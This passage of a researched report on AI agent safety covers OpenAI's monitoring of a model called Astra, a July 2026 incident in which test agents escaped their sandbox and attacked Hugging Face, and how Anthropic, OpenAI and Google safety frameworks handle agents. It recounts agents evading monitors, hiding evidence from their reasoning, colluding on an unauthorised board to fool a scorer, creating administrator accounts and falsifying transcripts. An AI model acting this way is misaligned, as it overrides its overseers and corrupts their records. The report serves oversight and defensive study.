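Much of a monitor's value comes from reading the model's chain of thought, which may be incomplete or misleading. Fortune (2026) reported on research from Anthropic and others that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

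Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI tested how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model that can do this on request might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

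OpenAI then asked Astra to secretly sabotage reconstructed company systems while doing a real coding task. A sensitive monitor built for that test, with access to Astra's reasoning and actions, caught nearly every attempt. The production monitor did less well and sometimes did not give the sabotage the top priority, which pages the security team. In one run, Astra got a model running without monitoring by presenting the change as a permitted test.

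These tests measure whether Astra can evade monitoring when told to, not how often it would do so without being told. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning. But the number of such tasks is growing. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further than a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well.

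Customers who want to run their own monitor have less information than OpenAI does. The Stack quotes an AISI finding that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from the user API in long simulated cyberattacks. A customer's monitor would therefore have to rely mainly on the agent's actions.

A monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour may also miss an honest mistake. If the assistant mistakenly attaches last year's contract from a client with a similar name, its reasoning will still look like a careful attempt to do what the user asked.

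### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, though Sol also took part.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to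 steal the answers.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Another hesitated, then took a different agent's post of "GO" as authorisation and carried on.

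The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. They relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the report, although according to the published version, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests. It was using them mainly on its own coding agents and its main training runs, which it thought were riskier. According to Constantin, Pachocki said the company had underestimated the model. The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

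OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that the behaviour was visible, but probably flatters the monitor, because OpenAI improved its ability to recognise such behaviour after studying the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and staff had already failed to act on earlier warnings:

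- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.
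- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff opened a security incident. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the people in charge did not know about the message board.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the next day it linked the intrusion to its agents.

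Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. A company also needs a complete list of its agents to stop them all. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models involved was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running.

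The agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors use. A company with an email assistant should take its log from the mail server and file store, which the assistant cannot edit, rather than from the assistant's account of what it did.

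### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff it pages must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to stop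 it unless they could show that it was safe to go on.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic took a different view that August, considering a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its existing safeguards held. Whether they hold is hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI probably thought much the same about its own safeguards before July.

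A second pause followed within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of how it handles new models, OpenAI reported that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

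That count starts only when someone gives the order. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the agent can keep running for an hour before the order is given. Faster halting is still useful, but most of the possible delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

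### A rule for withdrawing access

A withdrawal rule needs a named signal, a deadline, someone able to stop the agent, and a way to undo its actions. OpenAI had signals in May and June, but no rule that required a stop in response. Summer Yue saw at once that her agent was deleting her email, but could not stop it from her phone.

For the email assistant, an invented rule might look like this:

| Signal | What changes, and how soon | How to repair the damage |
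|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys an instruction planted in an email | The mail server blocks all sending and deleting within one minute | Cancel unsent messages, remove new forwarding rules and search other inboxes for the same email |
| A private file goes to the wrong person | Every message to an outsider needs approval within 15 minutes | Ask the recipient to delete the file, tell the client and change any password it contained |
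| The assistant deletes mail nobody asked it to delete | The mail server blocks deletion within one minute | Restore the messages from a folder that keeps them for 30 days |
| Nobody answers a serious alert for ten minutes | The assistant becomes read-only automatically | Review everything it did since the alert |

Any user should be able to stop the assistant, because a mistaken stop causes a few hours of inconvenience. Only a security officer should be able to restore its access, after checking that someone has found and fixed the cause. OpenAI's revised procedures also specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

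The operator should stop the assistant by cancelling its credentials at the mail server, so that stopping it does not depend on the assistant obeying a message. The stop must also cover anything the assistant has set up, such as a forwarding rule or a helper agent, because these could keep running after the assistant has stopped. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra created an hourly helper agent with its own permissions.

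Repair is the weakest part of any such rule, because nobody can recall an email from another company's server. But the company can hold each message to an outsider for ten minutes, which gives a monitor working alongside the assistant time to cancel it. Few clients will notice the delay. It does not help if nobody recognises the mistake until the client calls.

### Why permission limits must come first

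A permission limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas a monitor has to detect one before it can respond. Suppose an attacker takes over the assistant and makes it send one message a second. If an hour passes before someone orders a halt, 3,600 messages will have gone out, or about 20 if the mail server accepts only 20 outside messages an hour. The limit also works when the monitor misreads the assistant's reasoning, or when the company uses a connection that the monitor cannot pause.

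Monitoring is still worthwhile because permissions can never match a task exactly. An assistant that may read the client folder and write to clients has permission to send one client's file to another, and only a check that compares the action with the request can detect the error. Limits can also fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents escaped in July through flaws nobody knew about. Running the monitors would have given staff a second chance to stop the agents.

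OpenAI says that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable, and hopes that future models will never trigger its monitoring. A company that adopts an agent can't do much about the model's alignment, but it controls the agent's permissions. It should set those permissions by asking what the agent could do in an hour with the monitor switched off. If the agent could email the whole client list, its permissions are too broad, however good the monitor is.

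## What developers' safety frameworks say about agents

By the time a company adopts an agent, the developer of the underlying model has already decided whether it was safe enough to keep training, to use internally and to sell. The largest developers make these decisions under safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the severe dangers the developer watches for, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, and the safeguards it then needs.

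Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when, as it later recalled, language models were essentially chat interfaces. OpenAI followed within months and Google in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. The table shows the part of each framework that comes closest to covering agents that act without authorisation.

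| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy reliance on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could raise the odds of a global catastrophe | High ability in cybersecurity | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control |
| Required response | A published account of the risk and the monitoring | Safeguards against unauthorised action before large-scale internal use | An assessment of the remaining risk, and more safeguards if it is too high |
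| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Internal use | Covered if the risks significantly exceed those of earlier models | Covered for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covered for high-risk uses, such as automating AI research |

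### From autonomy to access

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomy as a danger in itself. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to survive, spread and acquire resources without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it had described did not require stronger safeguards.

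OpenAI had a similar category called Model Autonomy, which it split up in April 2025. It kept AI that speeds up AI research as a category with thresholds. It moved long-range autonomy and replication to a list of research topics because it had not yet worked out well enough how they would cause severe harm.

These changes are defensible, because an agent that can work alone for a week but cannot reach anything important is not very dangerous. But if autonomy alone is a poor trigger, a framework for agents needs to account for what they can reach, and only Anthropic has made access part of a threshold.

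### Anthropic's usage threshold

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that automates research. The remaining one, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The threshold applies when all of the following are true:

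- people rely heavily on the system;
- it has extensive access to sensitive assets;
- it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own;
- it could therefore plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

Whether a model meets this threshold depends on where it is used. An email assistant at a furniture company might meet the first three conditions, but nothing it could do to the company's mail would make a global catastrophe more likely. If the same assistant managed mail for the people who approve new AI models, it could delete a warning about a failed safety test. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where AI systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety. It might later apply inside governments.

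The threshold depends on what the system could do if it were directed towards sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, so a system that has never misbehaved can still exceed it. This is sensible, because good behaviour on low-stakes tasks provides little evidence about what an agent will do once it can change its developer's code.

Anthropic does not define "highly relied on", "extensive" or "moderate", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same agent meets the threshold. A developer could make the threshold easier to check by reporting how much of its code is written by agents without human review, how many critical systems agents can change, and how long they work before a person checks their work.

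Once a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can be simple at first and rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to support the argument by dividing up access inside the company, reviewing the code that agents write, monitoring the agents' behaviour, testing whether the agents could commit sabotage unnoticed, and looking for any tendency to deceive.

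### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make that strong argument. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It expects to meet the recommendation too, but does not guarantee this, partly because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

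For each threshold, Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The two are similar for help with known biological weapons, because Anthropic already uses the main safeguards it recommends. They differ most for automated research, which is also the threshold that agents working inside Anthropic are most likely to reach.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If models normally become nine times more capable in a year, measured by the computing power that would have produced the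 same improvement, they would become 81 times more capable (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

At this level, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish results with outside review. These steps are worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to show that the risk was low.

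Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

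Anthropic's framework requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model over the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The policy covers agents that only Anthropic's staff use. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose misalignment or automation risks well beyond those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Through these rules, outsiders learn about agents they would otherwise know nothing about, though often only after the agents have started work.

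### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability this closely only if it can identify a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, the danger is new compared with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

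A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. It might find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

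A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not define that standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, with the update still unfinished, and released the model two days later. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to check them against.

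### Misuse and unauthorised action in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user who gets a model to cause severe harm and for a misaligned model that causes it without being asked. In each case, the company must argue that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. That argument can rest on several of the measures that a cautious company would use for an email assistant.

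| Danger | Argument | Supporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The model will not help | Training it to refuse, and testing the refusals with determined attackers |
| Malicious user | OpenAI will catch the user in time | Automated monitoring, human investigators and account bans |
| Malicious user | Only trustworthy people have access | Identity checks, and release to gradually wider groups |
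| Misaligned model | The model cannot do it alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misaligned model | The model follows its values or instructions | Realistic tests and records of past use |
| Misaligned model | Oversight will stop it | A monitor, human approval and logs that the agent cannot edit |
| Misaligned model | It lacks the necessary access | Sandboxes, few credentials and limited internet access |

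OpenAI's safety framework presents staged release only as a defence against malicious users. Staged release can also limit the damage from a misaligned model, but OpenAI relies mainly on permissions and oversight for that. The framework groups a model that an attacker has taken over with misaligned models, so it would cover a prompt injection that could lead to severe harm.

OpenAI suggests testing a monitor by training an agent to be as hostile as the testers like and counting how often the monitor catches it. It also suggests testing a sandbox by giving the model a version with simpler security controls. If the model cannot escape that version, the real sandbox is more likely to contain it.

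*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written when version 2 came out, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. It also criticises the lack of any stated level of assurance, concluding that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Both criticisms are mostly justified. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. People would rely heavily on such an agent, and it would probably have wide access to OpenAI's code, which is the situation Anthropic's usage threshold describes. Yet at this level OpenAI requires only stronger security controls. It lists a misalignment report only as a "potential" response for any High or Critical model with long-range autonomy.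 As for assurance, OpenAI's advisers must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not define either phrase.

The framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of what models can do. An existing model may also need a new assessment if a significant new feature makes an earlier one out of date, but only if the change could plausibly take the model over a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Connecting Astra to a payment service probably would not require a new assessment.

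The requirement for safeguards against unauthorised action is also limited at the High level, where it applies to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which may not count as a deployment.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews each model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

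In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) based *OpenAI preparedness team* on that report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

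Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. The reorganisation does not by itself change who approves a release, because the framework gives that role to the advisory group and the chief executive. It could still affect the advice they receive. An agent that breaks into a system to cheat on a test raises questions about both cybersecurity and misalignment, and somebody has to consider them together.

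OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August, the same day as its denial. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023, although OpenAI had reorganised its categories and levels in 2025. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. The company was working on a separate framework for this. Such a rule would apply during training, before anyone considers releasing a model, which is when the Hugging Face agents caused trouble.

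### Google's warning levels

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe but still significant harm. It has set these for weapons and misalignment.

The misalignment level is the most relevant to agents. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google must then assess the risk periodically, considering the model's tendencies and the defences around it. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google must add protections, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought in high-risk work.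 Before April 2026, misalignment was only an exploratory part of the framework.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical level as an early warning, in case a model crosses that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. The response usually involves safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold instead.

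Suppose Google sets an alert at 50 successes on 100 simulated attacks, and a new model achieves 58. If experts find that the simulations have become much easier than real attacks, raising the threshold to 70 is reasonable. But a company under pressure to launch could use the same rule to cancel a valid alert. Google does not commit in the framework to announcing such a change. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change would let outsiders tell the two cases apart.

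Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough for its own staff. It requires safeguards against misalignment for high-risk internal use as well, such as agents that build security systems or automate AI research. An assistant that sorts an employee's email would probably not count as high-risk, unless the inbox gave it a way into those systems.

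Google's framework does not specify whether a product manager, a safety committee or the chief executive makes the final decision to accept a risk on the company's behalf. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating concerns.

### Google's exception for small releases

Google normally does a full assessment before it first releases a frontier model outside the company. A footnote allows it to skip the assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers. The people responsible must first conclude that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had already reached a tracked or critical level. For a critical level, they also need a safety case.

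This is a reasonable rule for misuse. If Google gives a model to 50 people it knows well, the chance that one of them is planning a chemical attack is tiny, and early testers may find faults that the full assessment would miss. The condition also makes Google assume the worst case, so it cannot skip the assessment just because it hopes the model is weak.

The rule suits agents less well because Google defines a low-risk release by its size and privacy and doesn't mention permissions. If fifty testers connect an agent to their real inboxes, they expose the private mail of everyone who has written to them, and an attacker can email any of the testers. One tester who gives the agent an administrator's password could cause more damage than thousands of people who use it only to write drafts. Google could close this gap by limiting the exception to agents that have read-only or draft-only access,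 or that use test accounts without real data.

### Why ordinary harm triggers none of the frameworks

Most of the harm an email assistant can do falls far below all of these thresholds. The table compares ordinary accidents with invented versions that a framework could cover.

| Event | Ordinary version | Version that could concern a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked inbox | The assistant sends a client's contract to a rival | An assistant at an AI company leaks the credentials that protect a dangerous model's weights |
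| Deleted files | The assistant empties its user's archive | An agent deletes the evidence that a new model failed a safety test |
| Unauthorised payment | The assistant pays a false invoice | An agent buys computing power to keep copies of itself running |

Ordinary harms from agents can be disastrous for the people involved. A leaked medical file could end someone's career, and a large enough false invoice could bankrupt a small firm. But OpenAI's definition refers to financial damage in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion. An agent that wrongly paid out $75,000 at a time would have to do so about 2.7 million times to cause that much damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Google's tracked levels are lower, but they concern weapons attacks and the loss of human control over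 AI, so a misdirected contract would not count there either.

The thresholds also apply to what a model can do or where people use it, so an accident by itself does not cross them. But Google considers past incidents when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI accepts records of past use as evidence about a model's values. One agent ignoring an instruction to stop would not change either company's conclusion, but hundreds of similar reports could weaken an argument that the model reliably obeys its users.

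The frameworks focus on severe harm, and the developers address other harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy for other concerns, OpenAI writes that its wider safeguards address many lesser harms, and Google describes its framework as an addition to its general safety practices. For agents, most of the protection against these other harms therefore comes from confirmation prompts before purchases, defences against prompt injection, and misalignment monitors. System cards report how well these measures performed.

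Safeguards built to prevent catastrophes can also help with smaller harms. The monitor that OpenAI introduced with Astra looks for deletions that nobody requested, whether they affect a power grid or one person's photographs.

Product rules and system cards still lack a framework's thresholds that require a decision. OpenAI reported that Astra sent data where it should not go in more than 4% of its difficult workplace tests, but none of the three frameworks sets a maximum leak rate for release. Product rules are also easier to loosen than frameworks. Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code by changing a setting, whereas changing its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board's approval and a public record of the differences.

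OpenAI has good reason to set the thresholds this high. It wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and people would soon stop following a rule that halted development after every misdirected email. Ordinary harms need their own thresholds that trigger smaller responses, such as removing one of the agent's permissions.

A company that uses an agent can adapt Anthropic's usage threshold by keeping the conditions about reliance, access and autonomy, and replacing the global catastrophe with the worst thing that could happen to its own clients. For example, it might require a new security review once the assistant handles more than half of all client correspondence, can open confidential files, and regularly works for an hour without anyone checking it. This would catch changes that a test of the model alone would miss, since an assistant's abilities may stay the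 same for a year while its users gradually depend on it more and connect it to more of their data and tools.

### Commitments to pause

The frameworks differ in how firmly they commit a developer to stop, even for the severe harms they cover. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

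Anthropic argued in its defence that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one company paused to work on safety while less careful companies continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that the tests already described were inconclusive, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements. For instance, the research organisation RAND says the highest security standard it has proposed is "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

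Anthropic's argument about competitors identifies a real problem, but any developer can use it. If every company refuses to pause because the others might continue, they all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic tries to deal with this through conditional commitments, which apply to models over its automated research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
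- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Companies also keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether either condition holds. A third commitment is to try to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it would cost no more, but this does not require a delay.

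Anthropic has not estimated how far it would fall behind by pausing, or how much its safety research would suffer. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra in early September, which shows that a developer can withstand at least a short pause. This is only weak evidence about a pause of six months or a year, which might have been necessary under Anthropic's old policy.

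The other two frameworks also make allowances for competition. OpenAI must in principle halt work on a Critical model regardless of what others do. But if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than its competitor. Google argues that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them. Even for a model that could automate AI research, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release and high-risk internal use, and explicitly not for further development.

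Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, and its current policy adds that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applies. A company that takes safety seriously might well do so, but any company is free to stop its own work. If Anthropic continues in a close race, outsiders can now argue only that it should have chosen to stop, whereas under the old policy they could argue that it had to stop because it had crossed a particular threshold without the required safeguards.

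## How developers have decided that a threshold was crossed

A capability threshold takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide this in five well-documented cases between May 2025 and November 2026. Two concerned biological weapons, one concerned cyberattacks, and two concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The cyberattack case was the only one in which the developer concluded that its tests had demonstrated the dangerous ability.

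### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

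The policy used a rule-out standard, which required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by raising its protections from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to ASL-3 and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while warning that models in the near future might need more protection. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and applied them anyway. Anthropic called this a proactive decision, but under its own policy the alternative was to delay the release, because it had not found that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

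Anthropic's announcement set out this reasoning but included no test scores. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published on the day of the launch, cites a Time article reporting that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and a rule-out standard requires only a suspicion of this kind.

The new safeguards used classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block help with extended weapons work. Anthropic did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past such defences, and planned to train new classifiers on any they found.

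ASL-3 also includes protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, the limit would slow a theft enough that someone might detect it. Copying a terabyte at one gigabyte an hour, for example, would take about six weeks.

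Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet shortly before it first had to meet it. Earlier versions of the policy did not require the company to defend against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have made little practical difference. But Anthropic both wrote the change and benefited from it, and a skilled employee with access to the weights is one of the more plausible thieves.

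Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it conceded that the available tests could not settle questions like this one.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that go with that level. The agent combined a web browser, a research tool that worked over many steps, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

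OpenAI had time to prepare for its models reaching the High level in biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025 the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security as its models approached that level.

The two companies took the same precaution but explained it differently. Outsiders could tell from Anthropic's policy that Opus 4 would not have needed the extra safeguards if the company had found it far enough below the threshold. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence, which could describe anything from a faint worry to a strong suspicion. Its announcement did not explain which findings had persuaded it or what it would need to see before dropping the High label.

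OpenAI applied the label to the whole launch, including the tools. This makes sense for an agent because a model that can search for papers, run an analysis and keep working for an hour may help a novice more than the same model in a chat window. The safeguards that came with the label concerned biology, so OpenAI used separate product controls for mistakes such as emailing a contract to the wrong person.

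### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

In the next case, Anthropic decided that a model had not crossed a threshold, but was uneasy about the decision. A model reached this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to apply ASL-3 security and write an argument identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

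On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 2.2 had included a simpler check, under which a model that could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was certainly not an automated researcher, but this check stops being useful once models can do those tasks.

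Anthropic responded by doing some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report with the announcement. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed little risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research before it could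 fully automate it.

Later evidence supported that objection. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, although no model could yet replace its researchers.

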